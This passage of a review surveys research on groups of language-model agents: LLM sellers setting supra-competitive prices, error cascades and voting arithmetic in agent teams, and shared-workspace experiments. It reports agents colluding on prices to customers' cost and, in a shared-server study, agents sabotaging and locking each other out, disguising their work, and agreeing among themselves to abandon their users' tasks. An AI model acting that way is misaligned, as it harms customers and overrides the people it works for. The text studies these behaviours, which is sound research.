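For the sellers, this is a social dilemma like the public-goods game. Undercutting raises a seller's profit from 34 to 41 for one period, but if both keep cutting, they end up with 22 each. Unlike in the public-goods game, cooperation here harms people who are not players. When the sellers "cooperate" at 1.92, their customers pay 0.45 more per unit and buy about 21 fewer units. No agent's instructions mention the customers' interests.

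Fish and colleagues compared two prompts for GPT-4 sellers that differed only in a few lines, and the sellers charged more than the competitive price under both. One prompt included a reminder that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability", and the sellers' profits came close to the monopoly level. The other included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and the average price was 1.69. Agents given the first prompt also said, when asked, that a lower price sells more, so the second prompt emphasized this point rather than adding new information.

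The agents' notes suggested they were avoiding a price war, but a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Fish and colleagues therefore reset past runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039, or roughly 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. The intervention also erased the rest of the agent's notes, but the erasure alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

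Economists explain collusion without an agreement by the threat of retaliation. A seller keeps its price high because it expects its competitor to answer a price cut by cutting too. The agents did retaliate, but weakly. For every 1.00 that a competitor's price was lower in one period, a seller's price was about 0.10 lower in the next under the first prompt, and about 0.02 lower under the second. Such small reactions would hardly make undercutting unprofitable, so the agents' caution may come more from what they expect a competitor to do than from what it did.

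### Newer models, more sellers and other wordings

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit about 27, both roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. This much more capable model still set high prices, though profits were no longer close to the maximum. They used only the first prompt, so they did not test whether the newer model is as sensitive to wording.

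Collusion also depends on how many sellers compete and how alike they are. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices 22 percent above the competitive level with two LLM sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. With two sellers, unequal information reduced the excess from 22 to 7 percent. Collusion broke down entirely when an LLM agent faced a seller that used Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns prices by trial and error. Real markets with many different sellers may therefore be less prone to collusion than the two-seller experiments suggest, unless most of the sellers buy the same pricing product.

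A change of wording can also fail to have its expected effect. Fish and colleagues changed the second prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which in theory should make retaliation less of a deterrent and lower the price. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because the new sentence mentioned the future. In a public-goods game described in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), contributions fell faster when the prompt was in Vietnamese than when it was in English.

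These results suggest that collusion is hard to prevent by inspecting agents one at a time. Fish and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which a merchant asks GPT-4 whether it would lead them into a cartel and gets a firm no. The merchant's instructions to seek profit would also look harmless, since every business wants profit. Inflated prices appear only when two such agents meet in a market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that even auditing both the prompt and the underlying model is not enough, because the same kind of agent can reach competitive or inflated prices depending on how sellers deploy it and which competitors it faces.

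### Whether cooperation amounts to a common aim

Two sellers that both charge 1.92 behave as if one owner were maximizing their joint profit. Under the test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose, they would count as a collective agent if this description also predicted their behavior when conditions change, but it predicts poorly. An owner of five firms would have no reason to charge less than an owner of three, yet with five LLM sellers, prices fall almost to the competitive level. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given the first prompt with one given the second, the second agent charged less and earned more at its partner's expense. Human cartels are fragile too, so these results do not rule out a common aim, but each agent's pursuit of its own profit is enough to explain the prices.

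The GovSim groups come closer to behaving as one would expect of a group with a view of its own. Their members agree on a limit, act on it, and sometimes bring a newcomer into line. But each agent also needs fish next month, so it benefits from preserving the lake's stock. Agents correcting others at a loss to themselves would be better evidence, and LLM agents did little of this in the public-goods game. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite, and GPT-4o agents never punished anyone.

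In the donor game, generous strategies persist after the agents that first wrote them are gone. This resembles a group's behavior continuing as its members leave, except that the experimenters' program gives every newcomer the survivors' advice.

Cooperation in the last round of a game is harder to explain by self-interest, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In Affonso's games with a known length of ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or may simply not apply the logic of a final round. Either way, every copy of the model has the same disposition, so a population of copies could cooperate reliably without forming any aim together.

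## Measurements of errors in orchestrated teams

In the pricing and public-goods games, each agent had its own payoff. The members of an orchestrated team don't have that conflict of interest, because they all work on one user's request. The team can still fail through an error cascade, in which one member makes a mistake and the others accept it and build on it until it determines the result. Error cascades are easier to measure than most group behavior because many of the tasks have right answers and the harness can record every message.

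### How a working team divides a job

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the team of agents behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent receives the user's question, makes a plan, and saves it outside its context window, because the harness cuts off contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time. Each has its own context window and a written brief with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. The subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings, which the lead agent merges before deciding whether to create more subagents. When the lead agent has enough information, a citation agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

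On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to identify every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the work among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. Anthropic says such teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens for the task. On a public test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance.

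Early versions of the system made mistakes that a single agent could not have made. When the lead agent gave three subagents the short brief "research the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while the other two duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Their facts were correct, but the lead agent had not told them who should do what. Longer briefs helped, as did rules on how many agents to use, such as one for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

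Human testers also noticed that early agents consistently preferred content farms (sites that publish cheap articles to attract search traffic) to better sources that ranked lower, such as academic papers. This fault would have been harder to find by adding agents, because if every subagent has the same habit, their agreement is not evidence that the sources are good.

### The arithmetic of chains and votes

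Suppose a job has 20 steps, each step depends on the one before, and each goes wrong 2 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the job succeeds with probability

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Now suppose later agents catch and repair 70 percent of the errors. Only 0.6 percent of steps then go wrong for good, and the probability of success rises to

(1 − 0.02 × 0.3)²⁰ = 0.994²⁰ ≈ 0.89

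The 89 percent success rate assumes that the checking agents never spoil a correct step. If they wrongly changed 1 percent of the correct steps, success would fall to 73 percent. At about 1.4 percent, checking would not improve success. When most steps are already right, a checker has many more chances to do damage than to help, so even a low rate of wrong changes can cancel the benefit of checking.

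Voting is the other common remedy. Three agents answer the same question and the majority decides. If each is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three agents that are each right 80 percent of the time always err on the same questions, a majority vote leaves accuracy at 80 percent. If they give identical answers on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, the vote raises accuracy to 84.8 percent. Voting can also lower accuracy. On yes-or-no questions that each agent gets right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of three independent agents is right 35 percent of the time.

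*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a design that relies on redundancy and consensus for reliability, rather than on more capable individual agents. How well this can work depends on the source of the errors. Voting easily corrects an error that occurs in one run but not the next. But if a model learned something false in training, all its copies share the error and will agree on the wrong answer. Using a different model or checking an outside source is more likely to break that agreement than adding more copies.

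### What goes wrong in recorded runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected traces, the records of what each agent wrote and did, from seven frameworks for building teams. Expert annotators drew up a list of failure types from 150 traces, and labeled traces separately to check whether they applied the list consistently. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.24 in the first round to 0.88 after they revised the definitions. A language model then used the finished list to label more than 1,600 traces.

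The list has 14 types of failure in three categories. In the April 2025 version, 41.8 percent of failures were system design problems, such as an unclear task or role. Another 36.9 percent were "inter-agent misalignment", here meaning breakdowns in communication and coordination, and 21.3 percent were failures to check the work properly. The vague brief about semiconductors would belong to the first category.

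*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of each of the other two, from teams estimating probabilities. In one team, the agents criticized each other's estimates, and the minority abandoned a correct view under pressure to agree. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the evidence they received had any substance. A third case, in which agents seeking consensus drifted to a midpoint, did not fit any of the 14 types cleanly.

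The shares indicate where designers might look for problems, but they do not measure how much harm teamwork does, because a single agent can also misread a task or skip a check. Only the second category is clearly specific to groups. Counting failures also does not show which ones decided the outcome.

The cause of a failure is often a matter of judgment. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of agents, found that failed runs often finish without an error message, so someone has to work out afterwards what went wrong. When three additional models judged the same final answers against the correct ones, they disagreed about the finer causes. Cemri and colleagues used a labeling model that could read whole traces, and they report that its labels agree well with human ones. Still, the exact percentages deserve less confidence than the broad finding that no single kind of failure dominates.

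### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the same tasks with single agents and with teams. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the prompts and tools the same. They also matched the maximum number of working steps, so a single agent could take more turns than any one member of a team. The teams had up to four agents, which they organized in four ways:

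- **Independent.** The agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralized.** A lead agent assigns the work, checks it and merges it.
- **Decentralized.** All the agents exchange messages in rounds of debate.
- **Hybrid.** A lead agent directs the others, which can also exchange some messages directly.

The table gives the average success rate of single agents and the relative change for two kinds of team.

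| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3 percent. Whether a team helped depended mostly on whether the job could be split into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another studied a company's filings and a third its operations. In Minecraft, a video game, each move depends on the last. A single agent assigned to craft a diorite wall looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which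 every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. Sending messages also used up effort that the team needed for crafting.

Web research is the closest match to what Anthropic's team of agents does. On that task, a centralized team with a matched budget gained almost nothing and a decentralized one gained 9.2 percent, compared with the 90.2 percent Anthropic reported. The tests and models differ, but the gap fits the company's view that much of the benefit comes from using more tokens. The result for financial analysis shows that dividing a job can also help without a larger budget.

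Teams tended to stop improving on a single agent once that agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. One exception was office tasks, where single agents scored 62.9 percent and decentralized teams improved on them by 5.6 percent. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so the smaller differences there could be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict performance. It picks the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations, which is useful for a designer, but it is much less informative about why teams succeed. It explains 37 percent of the variation in held-out results. A simpler version that uses only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 percent, so measures of how the agents coordinated add very little.

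The paper's "error amplification" figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. They are 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized ones, with a single agent at 1. These figures don't compare failure rates. Independent teams failed on 63 percent of tasks and single agents on 53 percent, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. After controlling for the other measures, error amplification did not significantly predict performance (*p* = 0.66).

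Kim and colleagues attribute the low figure for centralized teams to the lead agent, which can catch mistakes before it merges the results. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison with independent teams does not test how errors spread. Independent agents never read each other's work, so one agent's mistake cannot mislead another, but it reaches the final output unchecked. Their poor results are also not evidence against voting, because the final step does not include a vote.

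None of these teams was large. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built web applications together. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the effort. Total tokens rose throughout. This gives a rough idea of the size at which a team becomes wasteful, but token counts don't measure whether its work gets worse.

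### A false claim in a network

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a single false claim spreads through a team. They draw the team as a network with an arrow from agent *j* to agent *i* if *j*'s output goes into *i*'s context. An agent has adopted the claim if its output asserts it or relies on it, so an agent that mentions the claim in order to reject it does not count. If *sᵢ*(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*, then

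*sᵢ*(t+1) = (1 − *δ*) *sᵢ*(t) + (1 − *sᵢ*(t)) [ 1 − Πⱼ (1 − *β sⱼ*(t)) ]

where the product runs over the agents that *i* reads. The first term covers agents that already held the claim and have not dropped it, and *δ* is the chance of dropping it in a given round. The second covers new adoptions, and *β* is the chance that reading one agent that holds the claim is enough to pass it on. With *β* = 0.37, an agent that reads two such agents adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.63², or about 0.60. Epidemiologists use equations of the same kind for infections.

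While few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if

*β ρ*(*A*) > *δ*

Here *A* is the matrix of which agents read which others. Its spectral radius, *ρ*(*A*), measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. If every agent in a group reads four others, *ρ*(*A*) equals 4.

To estimate *β* and *δ*, Xie and colleagues put a known false claim into teams with different networks and traced it from round to round.

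| Network | *β* | *δ* | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layered | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layered, with links inside layers | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Decentralized | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

In every network, *δ* was very low, meaning that agents almost never dropped the claim once they had accepted it. At the decentralized network's rate of 0.025, a group in which everyone reads four others would stay below the threshold only if *β* were under 0.00625, so that an agent accepted a neighbor's false claim less than once in 160 readings. Getting agents to reconsider claims they have accepted may therefore be as important as making them sceptical at first. Xie and colleagues add a layer to the messaging system that traces each claim to its origin and intervenes when needed, and report that it kept the false claim out of the final result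 in at least 89 percent of runs.

The criterion can miss the spread of errors in teams without loops. In a strictly one-way chain, no message returns to an agent that has influenced it, so *ρ*(*A*) is zero and the criterion predicts no growth, but an error at the start can still reach every later agent. Such teams need a different test. The equation also treats each reading as a separate chance of persuasion, which is doubtful for copies of one model, since a claim that convinces one will probably convince the next. Xie and colleagues fitted the two numbers separately for each network, so the close fit shows that the equation can describe such curves, but not that it would predict the curve of a new team.

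### Whether later agents correct or amplify

Agents in a chain could also correct the work they receive. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. A program split every answer into single claims and scored them from 0 to 1 with help from a language-model judge. Higher scores mean that reference facts supported the claims less well.

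In the three-agent chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Between one agent and the next, 54.6 percent of the tracked claims were corrected or weakened, and only 7.3 percent became worse. Errors therefore seem to have shrunk along the chain rather than cascaded, but factual accuracy also slipped, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents deleted or overcorrected 15.2 percent of claims, and some of what they removed was true. A single agent working alone had an accuracy of 0.792, slightly higher than the chain's.

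The fall in the score may come from differences between the models rather than from the chain. The chains used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. GPT-5.3's average over all its answers, 0.417564, is exactly the average for first agents in the two kinds of chain, and Llama 3's average, 0.272413, is exactly the score of the third agents. The models therefore seem to have worked in a fixed order, with GPT-5.3 first and Llama 3 last. If Llama 3 writes answers that score lower on this measure, the score would fall by the third step even if no agent had corrected another. Running the same chains in reverse order would show whether the fall depends on the model or on its position in the chain.

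### Predicting a team's errors from its members

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use measurements of individual agents to try to predict how far an error will travel. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), compares two runs of the same team on the same question, one with an added error. For each agent, it measures how much the error changed the agent's input and how much it changed the output. If one agent passes on 80 percent of a change in its input and the next passes on 50 percent, the model predicts that 40 percent of the original change will get through both. If the error can take several routes, the model adds up the contributions of all of them.

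In matrix form, which also covers errors of one kind turning into another, the predicted change in the final answer is

*ŷ* = *C* ( *I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ ) *M B z*

where *z* is the size of the added error, *B* describes where it enters, and *M* how the agents respond to it. Each further power of *W* carries it one more step through the team, and *C* picks out the final answer. The number of steps is finite because REPA treats every call to an agent as a separate point, even when the same agent works twice. The method therefore handles the one-way chains on which Xie's criterion gives no guidance.

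Yu and colleagues tested a method that predicts how strongly errors affect a team by tracking them from agent to agent. They used questions that require combining facts from several documents, with three Qwen models and six ways of organizing a team, and compared the predicted ranking of the set-ups with the measured one. The rank correlation averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that went directly from the added error to the final answer and ignored the steps in between. Tracking how an error moves between agents therefore gave better predictions than using only its starting point and size.

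REPA is better at ranking set-ups than at predicting the size of their effects. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The average error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on a scale of 0 to 1, only slightly lower than the direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26. The measurements depend on a language model that scores how much two texts differ. Yu and colleagues later checked such scores against those of other models, but caution that this does not validate the scores behind their original predictions.

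Even so, a designer who can help only one agent can use REPA to choose which one. Giving retrieved evidence to that agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16 percent more tokens than giving none.

One result from these experiments supports the voting arithmetic: a team can often make up for one misinformed member, but not for a mistake that all its members share. When Yu and colleagues gave the same false information to every agent that read the shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model. When they gave it to only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

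### Whether better models remove the problem

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, and the gain in a long chain can be large. If the error rate per step fell from 2 to 0.2 percent, the 20-step job would succeed 96 percent of the time instead of 67. But users may then give agents longer jobs, and because errors still compound, the success rate would be back at 67 percent at 200 steps.

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough to prevent failures, because even an organization of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. Their traces came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are several generations old, so the conjecture needs newer evidence. Kim and colleagues found that stronger models did better in every arrangement, but that the advantage of a team shrinks as the single agent improves. In some cases, then, using only one agent may be the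 best protection against errors cascading between agents.

The largest of Yu's three models, with 122 billion parameters, was the most accurate in every arrangement without added errors. Yet its teams lost 21 to 33 points when all the agents received the same false information, and it was no better than the smaller models at resisting a shared mistake. These results cover one family of open-weight models, and the frontier models of 2026 might do better. Still, there is little reason to expect capability alone to make identical copies err independently. Developers can also train agents to work together, which might reduce communication failures but could leave a shared false belief uncorrected.

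### Cascades and group-level agency

A cascade can be collective behavior. In the team that abandoned its correct minority view, one member had been right, so the group's error came from the exchange between members. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that interactions can cause accidents even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. But if all the agents would have given the same wrong answer alone, their joint error is only an accumulation of individual errors.

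A team in a cascade may well have a representation in List and Pettit's sense, because the false claim is in its shared context and its members act on it. But the team has no aim that the claim serves. A cascade is the first of two kinds of failure that *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes. Agents fail "incompetently" when they are unreliable, and "competently" when they pursue their own goals in ways that cause trouble for the group.

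When it works well, Anthropic's team of research agents comes closer to being an agent itself than a team in a cascade does. It has a goal and a plan, divides the work, and starts new searches if the first ones find too little. But the user supplied the goal and Anthropic designed the structure, so its agency is designed. A cascade makes the team worse at reaching that goal.

Xie and colleagues describe "consensus inertia" in cascades, where a team's agreement on an error persists over many rounds. The low values of *δ* are enough to account for this, because each agent keeps rereading a context in which the others have repeated the claim, but the persistence could be mistaken for a group defending its view. The kind of test suggested for the groups that settled on "k" could distinguish the two explanations. If an experimenter deleted the claim from every agent's context, a team defending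 it would try to restore it. If the agents had only been rereading the claim, it should disappear, unless one of them would have made the same mistake alone.

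## Experiments in simulated worlds and shared workspaces

Agents in a simulated world or shared workspace stay for hours or days, and whatever one builds, writes or breaks remains there for the others, whereas a team that answers one question leaves little behind. Researchers can use these settings to see whether agents take up different jobs, make rules for each other, or continue work that another agent began.

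### Project Sid

In *Project Sid* (2024), an early large-scale attempt, the company Altera put from 10 to more than 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft. Altera reports that the agents developed specialized roles on their own, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on cultural and religious ideas.

Altera's set-up supplied much of this. The religion was Pastafarianism, a parody faith, and it spread from agents that Altera had made its priests. The rules concerned a tax that Altera had written into the starting laws. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can pass on beliefs and rules than that they would invent them. To keep the society running, Altera also added mechanisms to break loops in which some groups endlessly exchanged polite remarks or chased goals they could not reach, according to Üren (2025), in *Bin yapay zeka kendi köyünü kurdu*.

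*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) makes a similar objection to simulated societies in general, from a 2023 town of 25 agents to later simulations with much larger populations. Their designers built the environments to bring out social behavior, and that behavior has consequences only inside the simulation.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

The experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) are closer to paid work, and all of them used the company's own Claude models. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had the same prompt and shared a forum, but each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). Anthropic asked them to review each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new.

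The group found 266 flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, using 27 million tokens, and 41 with Opus 4.8. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview agents that had no contact with each other, and assigned each a particular part of the code within the projects' core directories. These separate agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 tokens per flaw, compared with about 100,000 for the group. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories. If only flaws in those directories count, the group used about 200,000 tokens per flaw, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

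The separate agents had neither the forum nor a choice of where to look, so the comparison cannot show which made the difference. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, which suggests that the choice of where to look mattered a lot. A fairer control would let 45 agents without a forum choose where to look.

The agents all started from the same prompt, but they built their own tools and came to specialize to some extent in particular types of flaw. This could be a division of labor, or each agent could have kept doing whatever first worked for it. Telling these apart would require knowing whether agents left a type of flaw alone because another agent was already working on it.

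### Building one game together

Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. This task made the agents depend on each other more than a search for flaws does, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil anyone else's work. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. To change the shared code, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposal that stays separate until someone merges it.

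Groups of 80 agents on the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but they avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 worked extensively on each other's files and still merged most of their changes.

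All the models built bad games, with interfaces that Anthropic calls inscrutable. The form of organization also made little difference, whether the prompt told the agents to form teams, listed the teams to form, or made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. On this task, at least, how a group worked together depended more on the model's default behavior than on the organization specified in the prompt.

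### The cost of acting alike

Some of the problems arose because agents made similar choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of changes) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group was free to make anything impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by calculating the paths of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects had similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

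Similar behavior among agents does more damage when they share a scarce resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests, about one in 20,000. The same problem arises when many assistants call one capped service. It looks more like accumulation than emergence, since each agent was probably doing what it would have done alone.

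In a pricing game with three to eight sellers, agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price when they compete, so matching alone does not prove collusion. The explicit agreements are stronger evidence, and they suggest that communication could sustain collusion among more sellers than we would expect from the pricing experiments without messages.

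### Misplaced trust and unshared evidence

Two of the experiments tested how agents weigh what others tell them. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped enough for it to notice contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent.

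The second is known from psychology as a hidden-profile task. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all know favor the wrong option, and each fact that would reveal the right one is known to only one agent. Across 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups on the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time. Groups that chose wrongly relied on what everyone already knew, and the decisive facts either did not come up or did not change the outcome.

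Error cascades occur when agents believe each other too readily, while hidden-profile groups fail when they give too little weight to the one member that knows better. Anthropic concludes that making agents generally more suspicious or more trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can apparently get better at telling the two situations apart.

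### Contradictory tasks on one server

Behavior that Anthropic had observed in real deployments inspired another experiment. Three copies of one model, working on the same server, each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own by shutting each other out of the server, stopping each other's programs, and disguising their own work as another agent's. One agent on Mythos Preview considered locking the others out and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable.

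A run could end by force, by passivity (all but one agent gave up), or by truce (all three agreed on a way to stop). With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In the truces, agents realized that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They often removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in.

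No instruction mentioned sabotage. A test of single agents would have missed this behavior, because an agent working alone on the server would have had nobody to sabotage. The number of runs makes this one of the best-supported results from any shared environment. The experimenters created the conflict of goals by assigning three tasks that could not all succeed, but the agents added the suspicion and escalation.

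In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter with a tournament. They agreed to compare the performance of the three versions, each in a different language, and keep the winner. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favor Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the tasks their users had set. This comes close to a group decision in List and Pettit's sense, because the agents adopted a procedure and two of them then followed its result against their own aims. However, the procedure only ended a dispute, and the three agents had no further aim in common. Users may not find the peaceful outcome reassuring, since the agents decided among themselves whose instructions to drop.

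Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents naturally produces coordination. Its results are more favorable to capable models than this conclusion implies, since Mythos 5 did best at spotting lies, pooling facts and reaching a truce. However, the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and a more capable agent can use force sooner.

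### Stigmergy

The agents on the server first learned of each other through changes they had not made. Those changes led to conflict, but agents can also coordinate through such traces. Biologists first described this process, called stigmergy, in termites. Ants use it to find routes. An ant that has found food leaves a scent on its way home. Other ants follow the scent and add their own, while the scent on little-used routes evaporates. Most of the colony ends up on a good route, although no ant has compared the routes or planned anything.

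Stigmergy therefore does not require a common aim, or even awareness of other agents. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* argues that stigmergy can explain how cooperation evolves among agents that cannot foresee the consequences of their actions. The paper also argues that as a shared medium becomes larger and more reliable, each agent influences it less and is influenced by it more, until it is simpler to think of the medium as directing the agents.

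For LLM agents, the trace is often text or code, so it can contain a reason, an instruction or a working program. Abrahamsson and colleagues ran their shared scratch store with nine models from three companies and report that agents coordinated through it without knowing that it was shared, and an independent replication found the same. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) uses an even simpler setup, in which three agents remember nothing from one turn to the next and share a store of text that gradually decays. The agents have to keep rewriting text to preserve it, much as ants have to renew a trail. Across several runs and combinations of models, they divided up roles, worked out rules for managing the store, and developed myths and imaginary worlds.

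### SwarmWorld

Pal, Wang and Buehler of MIT tested stigmergy with far more agents in SwarmWorld, published in August 2026. The Vietnamese news site Soha describes a map of 72 by 54 squares with scattered materials such as chitin, cellulose and seaweed. Droughts, storms and pollution strike at intervals. Two hundred agents start as equals with the long-term task of helping the environment withstand these shocks better by collecting materials, experimenting, building devices and writing programs to control them. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) explains that a simulator with fixed rules determines whether a device works, so agents cannot succeed just by persuading each other.

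The experiment has four conditions, which separate talking from inheriting other agents' work.

| Condition | Talking, notes, teaching and trade | Copying others' control programs | Shared world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | yes | yes | yes |
| No communication | no | yes | yes |
| No explicit culture | no | no | yes |
| Independent search | no | no | no |

In the condition without explicit culture, agents also cannot see who made a device or which earlier version it came from. They notice only physical changes, such as a shrinking supply or a new machine. In the independent search, each of 100 agents works alone in its own world, and the researchers take the best result on each measure.

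According to Envisioning, most reuse of other agents' designs began with an agent observing an existing device rather than with a message. In one case, an agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent found it, copied the program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed the new version in its own device to compare the two.

Nobody assigned roles, but some agents ranged widely and experimented, while others stayed near the devices to build, program and maintain them. Agents changed roles as needs changed, which suggests a division of labor. The mature society consisted of local clusters around particular technologies, with a few agents connecting them. The paper, as quoted by Downes (2026), describes this society as "neither a globally synchronized collective nor a collection of independent agents".

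For the final test, the researchers removed all the agents and exposed their devices to a series of droughts, storms and pollution. The score measured how well all the devices together kept working. Shared worlds without explicit culture, where agents could neither talk nor copy programs, averaged 0.0446, 25 percent higher than the 0.0356 for the independent search. Sharing a world therefore seems to have been enough for an advantage.

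The size of the advantage depends on how the worlds are compared. A score that covers all the machines in a world favors the shared world, because it contains many builders' machines and an isolated world contains only one builder's. Choosing the best of 100 isolated worlds favors the independent search. The paper claims only a "bounded form of swarm advantage". Interaction helped most when agents had to build up and maintain a whole range of technology, but isolated agents could still compete at producing the single best device.

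The test shows that the agents' work can outlast them, but for a group aim to do so, newcomers would have to take it up. TerraLingua, a simulated world that Paolo and colleagues (2026) built at the company Cognizant, comes closer to testing this. Its agents must collect energy, and they have limited lifespans and know that they will die, but the objects they make remain. The examples in Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) include notes on where to find food and a record of a route across the map. Such notes pass on information, but it would be stronger evidence of a lasting group aim if an agent found a plan by an agent it had never met and carried it out even though doing so put it at a disadvantage.

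### The fifty-agent Minecraft colony

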